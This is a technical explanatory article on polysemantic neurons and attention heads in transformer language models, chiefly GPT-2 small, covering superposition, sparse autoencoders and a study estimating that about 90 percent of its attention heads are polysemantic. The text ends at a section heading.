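# Polysemantic attention heads and neurons: how common they are and why networks tolerate them

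## Neurons, attention heads and features in a transformer

A unit of a neural network is polysemantic when it does several unrelated things, and monosemantic when it does only one. Units are components defined by the network's architecture, which in language models usually means neurons or attention heads. The distinction matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, because someone who sees a polysemantic unit become active cannot tell from that alone which of its meanings applies. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 90 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small, a well-studied model, are polysemantic. A prominent explanation, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

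GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but much of the detailed work on single units has been done on it, and the sizes below are for this model.

### One token's path through the network

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 at once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", which the model has to predict at the last token, "to".

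The model starts by looking up the embedding of "to", a learned vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream at that token. Twelve layers follow, each consisting of an attention layer and then an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Both take the current vector $h$, compute something from it and add the result back:

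$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Because every step is an addition, the final vector is the embedding plus everything that the 24 attention and MLP layers have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. To "read" from it means to multiply it by some weights; to "write" to it means to add a vector. (GPT-2 also rescales the vector before each layer reads it. The formulas here leave that step out, as Elhage and colleagues do.)

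At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, one per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts these into probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 percent of the time. The correct name's average probability was 49 percent.

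The vector at "to" started with no information about Mary. MLP layers process each position separately, so an attention layer must have moved the name there. The heads with the largest direct effect of this kind are in the tenth and eleventh layers, and Wang and colleagues called them "name mover heads".

GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 64 dimensions per head and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer, according to the configuration reproduced in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). The table compares its dimensions with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, which are given in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).

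| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 80 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 64 |
| Attention heads in all | 144 | 5,120 |
| MLP neurons per layer | 3,072 | 28,672 |
| MLP neurons in all | 36,864 | 2,293,760 |

The most thorough counts cover small models, partly because one person can inspect 144 heads by hand but not two million neurons.

### What a neuron computes

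An MLP neuron in GPT-2 has a reading vector $w_{\text{in}}$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, each 768 numbers long, and a constant $b$. Given the residual stream vector $x$ at some token, its activation $a$ and its contribution to the stream are

$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

The dot product is large when $x$ points roughly the same way as $w_{\text{in}}$. The nonlinearity GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones almost to zero. For example, 3 becomes 2.996 and −3 becomes −0.004. The MLP layer's output is the sum of its 3,072 neurons' contributions and a constant vector.

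The only information the neuron passes on about a token is therefore the number $a$. If two unrelated inputs both drive $a$ to 3, the neuron adds the same vector for each, and later layers can distinguish them only by using the outputs of other neurons.

Many newer models use gated neurons instead. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), a gated design with the name SwiGLU has become a standard component of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation of such a neuron, leaving out constants, as

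$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where Swish is a curve much like GELU. The neuron now reads two directions and still writes along one. It can also do something that a plain neuron hardly can. When the gate is strongly positive, the sign of the second dot product determines whether the neuron adds its output vector or subtracts it. In one of their illustrations the gate vector stands for "a verb is likely next" and the other two vectors for the word "review", so that the neuron strengthens or weakens "review" only where a verb is due.

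A gated neuron with two reading directions can still represent a single concept. In many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the two reading vectors were nearly at right angles but seemed to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. Still, a count of meanings for GPT-2's plain neurons may not hold for gated ones, because a gated neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations both need an interpretation.

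### What a head computes

An attention head works on many tokens at once. For the current token $i$ it computes a query vector, and for each token $j$ up to and including $i$ a key vector and a value vector, all of 64 numbers. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the head's output is a weighted sum of the values, which one more matrix maps back to 768 dimensions:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

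The weights $A_{ij}$ form the attention pattern and sum to one for each $i$. Elhage and colleagues observed that the formula separates into two parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head takes information from. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ likewise form the OV circuit, which determines what information the head takes from those tokens and the form in which it is written. Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running the heads independently and adding their outputs, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes.

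The name mover heads illustrate both halves. Wang and colleagues found that these heads placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name in the test sentences. To test the OV half, they took the residual stream vector at a name token after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95 percent of the time for the three name mover heads, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

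An attention head can write any vector in a space of up to 64 dimensions, while a plain neuron can write only multiples of one vector. The vector a head writes depends on which tokens it attends to.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the current text is about pets or that the current sentence is a question. How a network represents it is a matter of hypothesis. The usual one, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail, is that each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$ in activation space (the space of all possible values of, say, the residual stream) and that an activation vector is a sum of the features present, each multiplied by its strength $f_i$:

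$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

A feature may be a complicated function of the text; only its representation as a direction in the residual stream is linear. The best-known evidence for linear representation comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen". The architecture also gives a reason to expect it. Neurons and heads begin by multiplying the stream by weights, so they can read a feature that lies along a direction in a single step, which they could not do if the feature were encoded nonlinearly.

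In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that they describe some concepts. The weak version has good support because simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in activations, and adding a concept's direction to the activations can change behaviour in the expected way. The survey lists several counterexamples to the strong version, including features spread over multiple interacting subspaces. The definition of "feature" is also unsettled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular.

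### Why people hoped to read neurons

If features are directions, nothing in the architecture favours the residual stream's 768 coordinate axes over other directions. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates, so asking what coordinate 417 means is pointless. Inside an MLP layer, a rotation would change the model's behaviour, because GELU acts on each neuron's value separately and the rotation would mix those values first. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture singles out its axes and makes features more likely, though not certain, to line up with them. Each attention head is a distinct unit for a similar reason, since it has its own softmax, but the 64 coordinates of its value vectors can be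 rotated freely.

Researchers hoped that neurons would be the natural units to interpret, partly because of experience with image models. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reported that random directions in activation space often looked interpretable, but less often than single neurons did. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They supported this interpretation with seven kinds of evidence, the last of which was a set of handwritten weights that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour.

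When each neuron has one meaning, a person can interpret the weight between two neurons directly. For example, the weights of one car detector in InceptionV1 show that it responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

### Tools for inspecting units

The oldest method is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the top-activating examples, the inputs on which a unit is most active. For the curve neurons, these are images with curves in the expected orientation. The method takes little compute, but it is correlational, and a list of only the strongest cases can miss a second meaning that produces weaker activations.

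Ablation tests a unit's causal role by replacing its output and observing what the model can no longer do. Replacing the output with zero is simple but noisy, because later layers may rely on the unit's average value. Wang and colleagues instead used the unit's mean output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar. A small drop in performance does not prove that a unit had no role in the task, because other units may compensate. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads that had not been doing the job took it over.

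A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the assumption that features coincide with units. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on activation vectors $x$ from one place in the model. In its standard form an encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \quad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}, \quad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

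ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of a candidate feature. Researchers usually fix the length of these columns at one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns, without making $z$ any sparser.

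Kissane and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder for each attention layer of GPT-2 small, using the concatenated outputs of the layer's 12 heads. Depending on the layer, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at a time, and the team judged about 80 percent of a sample of 30 features per layer to be interpretable. In a smaller model, they found a feature that activates when a token that came before "board" earlier in the text appears again. For example, it activates on "black" if the text has already mentioned a blackboard.

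SAEs have known faults. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, and that one feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger one. An SAE's features are better treated as one workable decomposition than as a list of what the network represents.

A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the vector it receives. For a layer of GPT-2 small, it would take the 768 numbers that go into the MLP and approximate the 768 that come out, using a handful of active entries in place of the 3,072 neurons. It can therefore substitute for the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only represents the activations at one point in the network.

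### Where the word "polysemantic" came from

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron predates the term. *Feature Visualization* showed that unit 55 of the layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to cats, foxes and cars, and concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. In 2020 Olah and colleagues discussed the same neuron under the heading "Polysemantic Neurons", their term for neurons that respond to multiple unrelated inputs. They described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

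The neuron does not seem to respond to some overlooked visual property that cat faces and car fronts share. Images adjusted step by step from noise until they activated it strongly contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. Olah and colleagues saw such mixtures arise in the layer after a car detector that responds to windows and wheels, where the network spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which they called superposition. Networks quickly become harder to interpret as their neurons take on more meanings, since a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 connections.

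The glossary by Olah and colleagues contrasts a polysemantic feature with a "pure" one, which responds to a single underlying variable. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects dog heads facing either left or right, and the network computes the two cases separately before joining them. Olah and colleagues did not count this neuron as polysemantic, because both of its triggers are dog heads.

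## What makes a unit polysemantic

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to more than one kind of input and those kinds are unrelated. The dog-head neuron responds to two kinds of input, but it isn't polysemantic because they are related. Whether a neuron responds to more than one kind of input, and whether those kinds are unrelated, are both partly matters of judgement.

Barez and colleagues formally define a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts each make it strongly active, and if changing those activations alters the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. The second condition rules out activity that no later layer uses. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Those responses are evidence only for the first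 condition. To establish the second, one would also have to show, for instance, that suppressing the neuron changes the model's predictions both on Korean text and on citations.

An attention head has no single activation to measure, so its "response" has to mean a role, which is defined by the tokens the head attends to in some kind of context and what it writes as a result. A name mover head that also matched closing brackets to opening ones would have two roles.

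### The level of description

The formal definition requires a unit's concepts to be distinct, but not unrelated. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Taken literally, this definition would make the dog-head neuron polysemantic, because "dog head facing left" is a reusable piece of information that InceptionV1 computes separately. Excluding such neurons requires the further condition that the concepts be unrelated, and whether they are depends on how one describes the inputs.

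*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two neurons from ResNet50, another image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, which have nothing obvious in common. The other responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Clock faces and combination locks are both round dials with marks around the edge, so the second neuron has three meanings if each object counts separately but two if these are grouped as "dials". A label as vague as "physical object" would reduce any neuron in the network to one meaning.

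Vague labels fail because they are poor predictors of what the neuron responds to. If the neuron detects dials, it should also respond to pressure gauges and rotary telephones, but not to round things without marks. Bricken and colleagues set a similar standard for describing a feature. The description should hold on diverse data, including artificial examples made to test it, and should also fit the feature's effect on later layers.

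These requirements also help with a unit that covers one broad category. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, sorted the texts that activate a unit into five groups and had both a language model and a person label each group. For one unit, nearly all the labels concerned measurements of time, including durations and times of day. Calling this unit monosemantic is reasonable if it also responds to time expressions outside the sample. If it responded to weeks and noon but not to minutes or decades, a list would describe it better than the category would.

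An observer can also see several meanings because the right concept has not occurred to them. In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024), the example is a small network that multiplies two independent numbers using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

Some of the network's neurons respond to $x+y$. A researcher who varies one input at a time will find that such a neuron fires when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large, and may record two meanings, although the single description "detects $x+y$" covers both. A reader of the post made the same point with a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Someone who has not studied thermodynamics would think it responds to warmth and, for some unrelated reason, to the mixing of gases.

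Chan thinks cases like the multiplying network explain some apparently polysemantic neurons, but not the clear ones in language models, whose triggers are almost certainly unrelated. That seems right for a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. When the triggers differ less, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which concepts the observer was prepared to consider.

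### The same information in rotated coordinates

Suppose the concepts are settled. Whether a neuron is polysemantic still depends on how the features lie relative to the neurons, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate with two features and two neurons. At first each feature has its own neuron, so that the activations are $n_1 = f_1$ and $n_2 = f_2$. Now rotate the representation by 45 degrees:

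$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

At a strength of 1, the first feature alone now gives the activations (0.71, 0.71), and the second alone gives (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, so if the features are unrelated, both neurons are polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers both feature strengths exactly: $f_1 = (n_1+n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f_2 = (n_2-n_1)/\sqrt{2}$.

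A nonlinearity can prevent this recovery. If each neuron applies a ReLU, $n_1$ becomes zero whenever $f_2$ is larger than $f_1$, which leaves only the sum of the two features. For rare features, though, this is only a weak reason to align them with neurons. The ReLU loses no information when only one feature is present, since $f_1$ alone activates both neurons equally and $f_2$ alone activates only the second. Chan argues more generally that the incentive to align features with neurons shrinks as features become rarer, because they seldom occur together.

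### Superposition requires overlap and recovery

The rotated pair is polysemantic but not in superposition. Shi and colleagues use a definition from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which refers to the directions of the features and does not mention neurons. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions. Every feature's direction $d_i$ must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, so that $d_i \cdot d_j \neq 0$. And a single decoder must be able to estimate every feature's value, $\hat f_i$, to within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$:

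$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(f_i)} \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the feature's average. The rotated pair fails the overlap condition. The recovery condition excludes features that overlap too much for their values to be recovered.

A single number can hold two features in this sense. Shi and colleagues take two independent features that are each either 0 or 1, and are 1 with probability $p$, and store only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It makes a mistake only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$, so

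$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For features present one time in a hundred, this is 0.99. The best linear decoder reaches only 0.5, however rare the features are. Whether features count as in superposition can therefore depend on the decoder allowed, which is why Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear from nonlinear superposition.

Older definitions, including Chan's, equate superposition with representing more features than there are dimensions. Under the newer definition, even a few features in a large space can be in superposition if their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues measure the number of recoverable features per dimension separately.

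When features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. Neel Nanda therefore writes, in a glossary quoted by Chan, that superposition among neurons implies polysemanticity but not the reverse. The features that share a neuron may still be related, though. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and rebuild lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The networks learned overlapping directions for words that tend to occur together, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Few people would call a neuron polysemantic if it responded to just those two words.

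Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables. Its proposed benefit, according to Shi and colleagues, is that the population's activity varies along more dimensions, which makes task conditions easier to classify. Superposition, by contrast, concerns recovering many features from few dimensions.

### Ambiguous words

If a neuron responds to "bank" in a sentence about loans and to "bank" in a sentence about rivers, it may be combining two concepts or it may just be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, set out to separate these possibilities. They compared the activations of MLP neurons at a target word in pairs of sentences of four kinds:

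| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which people have tagged the sense of each word, and covered 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest, Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words.

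To express how far the word itself matters more than its meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa divide the gap between those two conditions by the full range of similarity:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{same word only}} - S_{\text{same meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both the same}} - S_{\text{neither the same}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the word and its meaning contribute equally, and a ratio of 1 means that the meaning contributes nothing. In GPT-2 small the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as expected if the model represents the word first and its sense gradually over later layers. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not simply inherited from the token embeddings, which have a ratio of 0.71, but the evidence for this is thin in GPT-2 because only the first layer exceeds that value. The result also depends on the choice of synonyms. Because synonyms seldom mean exactly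 the same thing, meaning may contribute somewhat more than it appears to.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not remove the problem. Of the SAE features active on these words in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36 percent responded about equally to both senses. In GPT-2, a dictionary with four times as many features did no better. But a feature that responds equally to both senses of a word does not necessarily detect that word. Ait Hou and Hwa's example, feature 5132 of one GPT-2 dictionary, responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words and is active on 47.5 percent of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but a feature active on nearly half of all inputs can hardly identify a particular word. It might track grammar or something else that has little to do with either sense.

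Filtering out neurons that ignore word sense helped a little. A classifier that identified which sense of a word was in use reached 89.8 percent accuracy with the most sense-selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons, 88.3 percent with all neurons and 83.6 percent with those that ignored sense. Ait Hou and Hwa also tried ROME, which changes a model's stored associations by editing its MLP weights. They edited what the model predicted for one sense of a word and checked for side effects on the other. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised a measure of selectivity from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant gain.

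The study raises a serious problem for measures that infer superposition from overlap alone. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), for example, treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30 percent most active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the lists of most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB dataset overlapped by more than 60 percent. Two independent lists of that length would overlap by 30 percent anyway, and both kinds of review are full of words like "film" and "actor". Neurons that detect such words would appear on both lists without combining unrelated concepts.

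It is unclear how much such measures overstate the sharing. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied a standard polysemanticity score to their own sentences, about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated the neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word. They stress that this figure applies only to ambiguous words. After their correction, which they consider conservative, about 10 percent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic.

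### Strong and weak activations

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may share a theme that is missing from those that activate it more weakly. Even for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their seven kinds of evidence could not rule out other triggers that were rare or produced weaker activations.

Earlier work by OpenAI had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, as possibly monosemantic. Kopf and colleagues drew 1,000 excerpts from across the top 1 percent of the neuron's average activations, rather than only the very strongest. The excerpts fell into groups that included quantities and periods of time, personal experiences and opinions, and indefinite articles.

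Dividing a neuron's activation range into bands does not always separate its meanings. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the categories a neuron responds to overlap across activation levels, although *Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes assigning concepts to activation ranges.

The formal definition from Barez and colleagues requires "large" activations but sets no threshold. The threshold matters because weak activations can add up. For example, a neuron might reach 5 on one token in 10,000, always in legal text, and 0.5 on one token in 100, in all sorts of text. Averaged over all tokens, the weak activations would contribute ten times as much to the residual stream as the strong ones. "Legal text" would explain any strong activation well but would poorly predict the effect of removing the neuron. But the weak activations may just be interference that has no effect on later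 layers, and only an intervention can show whether they matter.

### How the working tests go wrong

The tests researchers use for polysemanticity err in different directions. Human labelling tends to make units look more monosemantic than they are, because people who look for a common theme in a unit's top examples will often find one. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. *Feature Visualization* had found neurons in InceptionV1 easier to interpret than random directions, so this bias may be stronger in some models than in others. The exception is when the labeller lacks the relevant concept, as in the entropy example.

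Automated description scores tend to overstate polysemanticity. One language model writes a short description of a neuron, a model then predicts the neuron's activations from that description, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. Chan cites the scarcity of high scores in GPT-2 as evidence of polysemanticity. A low score can also result from a clumsy description, poor predictions, or a neuron with a single role that is hard to put into words.

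Kopf and colleagues' clustering method allows for several meanings by always sorting a neuron's excerpts into five groups and describing each group. It scores the neuron as more polysemantic the less similar the descriptions are. The method groups excerpts of up to 512 tokens by their overall content, so a neuron that responds to one grammatical pattern could receive five dissimilar descriptions because the pattern occurs in texts on five topics. Human ratings correlated closely with the scores, but they came from one co-author who looked at six cases.

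The descriptions passed a stricter check. Kopf and colleagues generated new texts to fit each description and measured how well the neuron's activation distinguished those texts from ordinary text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single description from an older method. Some of that advantage comes from selecting the best of five, since doing the same with descriptions borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65.

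The test closest to the formal definition is to ablate a unit and check whether performance falls on two tasks. This counts too many units as polysemantic when the tasks share a step. For example, a head whose only role is to copy names will matter both for completing a story and for answering a question about it. The test also misses roles when other units compensate for the ablated one, as they did when Wang and colleagues removed the name mover heads, and it cannot detect roles in tasks that nobody tested.

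Small effects are also hard to distinguish from noise. Ait Hou and Hwa ablated groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. Removing neurons selective for one sense of a word raised perplexity on sentences with that sense by 0.55, but removing random neurons lowered it by 0.64. The same test for the word's other sense gave a much clearer increase of 2.62. Removing a single one of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons would usually have a far smaller effect.

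## The 90 percent estimate for attention heads in GPT-2 small

The 90 percent estimate rests mainly on one person's labelling. Robert Krzyzanowski, one of the study's two lead authors, looked at ten SAE features for each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and judged whether the ten had a common theme. He found one for 14 heads, which leaves 130, or 90.3 percent. Kissane and colleagues present this as a lower bound because one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has more than one role, and some of the 14 heads may have other roles that their ten features did not reveal.

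### Matching features to heads

Each SAE covered a whole attention layer, so the team needed a way to connect its features to single heads. They trained each SAE on the heads' concatenated weighted sums of value vectors rather than on the layer's final output, because the output matrix adds the heads' contributions together, making them impossible to tell apart.

The direction $d_i$ of each feature is therefore 768 numbers long, with 64 numbers for each head. The length of a head's slice, $\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert$, is a rough measure of how strongly head $k$ writes feature $i$. Dividing it by the total length of all 12 slices gives the head's attribution score:

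$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

Suppose a feature has a slice of length 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for a second head and zero for the other ten. The first head scores 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and the second 0.43. If all 12 slices were equally long, every head would score 0.083. A head scores highest on features that it writes almost alone, and spreading a feature across more heads lowers its main head's score. If the first head's slice stayed at 0.8 but the other 11 heads shared the rest equally, their slices would be 0.18 each and the first head's score would drop to 0.29.

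Krzyzanowski took the ten highest-scoring features for each head. For each feature, he could see the 20 texts that activated it most, a sample of weaker activations, the next tokens it made more likely, and the earlier tokens the heads had drawn the information from. The SAEs had about 344,000 features in all, with 24,576 in each of ten layers and 49,152 in each of the other two. He read at most 1,440, or 0.4 percent.

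Another way to match features to heads is to measure how much of the variation in a feature's activation comes from each head. This takes more computation because it requires running the model on text, whereas the attribution score needs only the SAE's weights. The two measures agreed fairly well on the heads where the team compared them, with a few exceptions. The team recommended the activation-based measure to anyone repeating the analysis.

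### The count

Krzyzanowski sorted the heads into four classes.

| Judgement of a head's ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything more varied | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90 percent estimate includes every head outside the first class. If heads with only one or two stray features are counted as monosemantic, 122 heads (84.7 percent) are polysemantic. Leaving out the four heads with two clear groups of features as well gives 118 heads (81.9 percent), but those four are polysemantic on any ordinary definition. The 81.9 percent is better described as the share of heads whose features did not fit even two groups.

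These choices change the result by only eight percentage points. The makeup of the largest class matters more, and the table doesn't show it. A head could be in that class because it had three distinct roles, because it had thirty, or because the reader couldn't make sense of several of its features.

### What the heads appear to do

Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 0.1 is the second head in the first layer. In layers 0 to 3, most features were about single tokens or pairs of adjacent tokens. The top six features of head 0.1 were all variants of the word "of". Features became more abstract in the middle of the network. Eight of the ten features of head 7.9 were about phrases of reasoning and justification, such as "just because" and "for which", and head 8.8's were about comparisons of quantity or time. Layer 10 had a head for counterfactuals and tense ("would have")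 and another for official titles. Layer 11 mostly returned to adjusting grammar and completing common word pairs.

Some candidate monosemantic heads have simple, recognisable roles. All ten features of head 6.9 concerned induction, the completion of a repeated sequence. If "A B" has occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes it more likely as the next token. Head 8.1 seems to do something similar with prepositions. Its ten features involved different prepositions, including "with", "from" and "to", but in each case the head attended to an earlier preposition and made it more likely to come next.

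In layer 6, 158 features had an attribution score of at least 0.5 for head 6.9, and 117 of them passed a rough automatic test for induction. The other 41 could belong to a second role, or the test could have missed them. The team first developed the test on a smaller model and describes it as prone to both false positives and false negatives.

Some of Krzyzanowski's labels agreed with earlier research, although he mostly did not know which heads others had studied. He identified induction heads, heads that attend to the previous token, heads that detect repeated tokens and heads that continue sequences such as "16, 17". This agreement supports his labels only if the earlier ones were right. He labelled head 3.0 a detector of repeated tokens because of eight of its ten features, which matched the label from Wang and colleagues, but *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) has since reclassified it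 as a "prefix-attention head".

The two induction heads in layer 5 are a better test, because their features suggested a difference that the team could check without SAEs. Many of the top features of head 5.1 were active only where at least two tokens in a row had been repeated, whereas those of head 5.5 needed just one. Kissane and colleagues measured each head's attention to the token that induction would predict, using random sequences with repeated stretches of different lengths. Average attention in head 5.1 rose from less than 0.3 to more than 0.7 as the repeated stretch grew beyond one token, while in head 5.5 it was already 0.7 with a single repeated token.

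They also replaced one of the repeated tokens in real examples of the longer kind, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. Looking at ten features was enough to find a real difference between two heads that earlier work had put in the same class.

### Testing head 10.2 without SAEs

The team directly tested whether one head, 10.2, has several roles. Some of its top features involved copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", where the second 8 repeats the first. Others involved the string of letters and digits at the end of a shortened web address, such as the part after "pic.twitter.com/".

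Kissane and colleagues wrote a set of artificial prompts for each task, ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 worsened the predictions more than removing any other head in the layer.

The two tasks do not seem to share a step that would explain this result. To copy a digit, the head has to find a particular earlier token, but the web addresses in these prompts had random endings, so there was nothing to copy. Both tasks call for short strings of characters. A head that made all such strings more likely would help somewhat with each task, but it would not favor the correct digit over other digits.

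Head 10.2 may have a third role. Following Wang and colleagues, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists it among the backup name movers, the heads that take over copying names when the usual heads are ablated. The label "copying" could cover both this role and digit copying, but not web addresses.

The experiment shows that head 10.2 is polysemantic, but it is much weaker evidence that the other 129 heads are. Attempts to confirm the roles of other heads on ordinary web text gave messier results, partly because the first hypotheses were too broad. For example, a head that seemed to continue sequences in general might continue only sequences of whole numbers.

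### Why the true share could be higher

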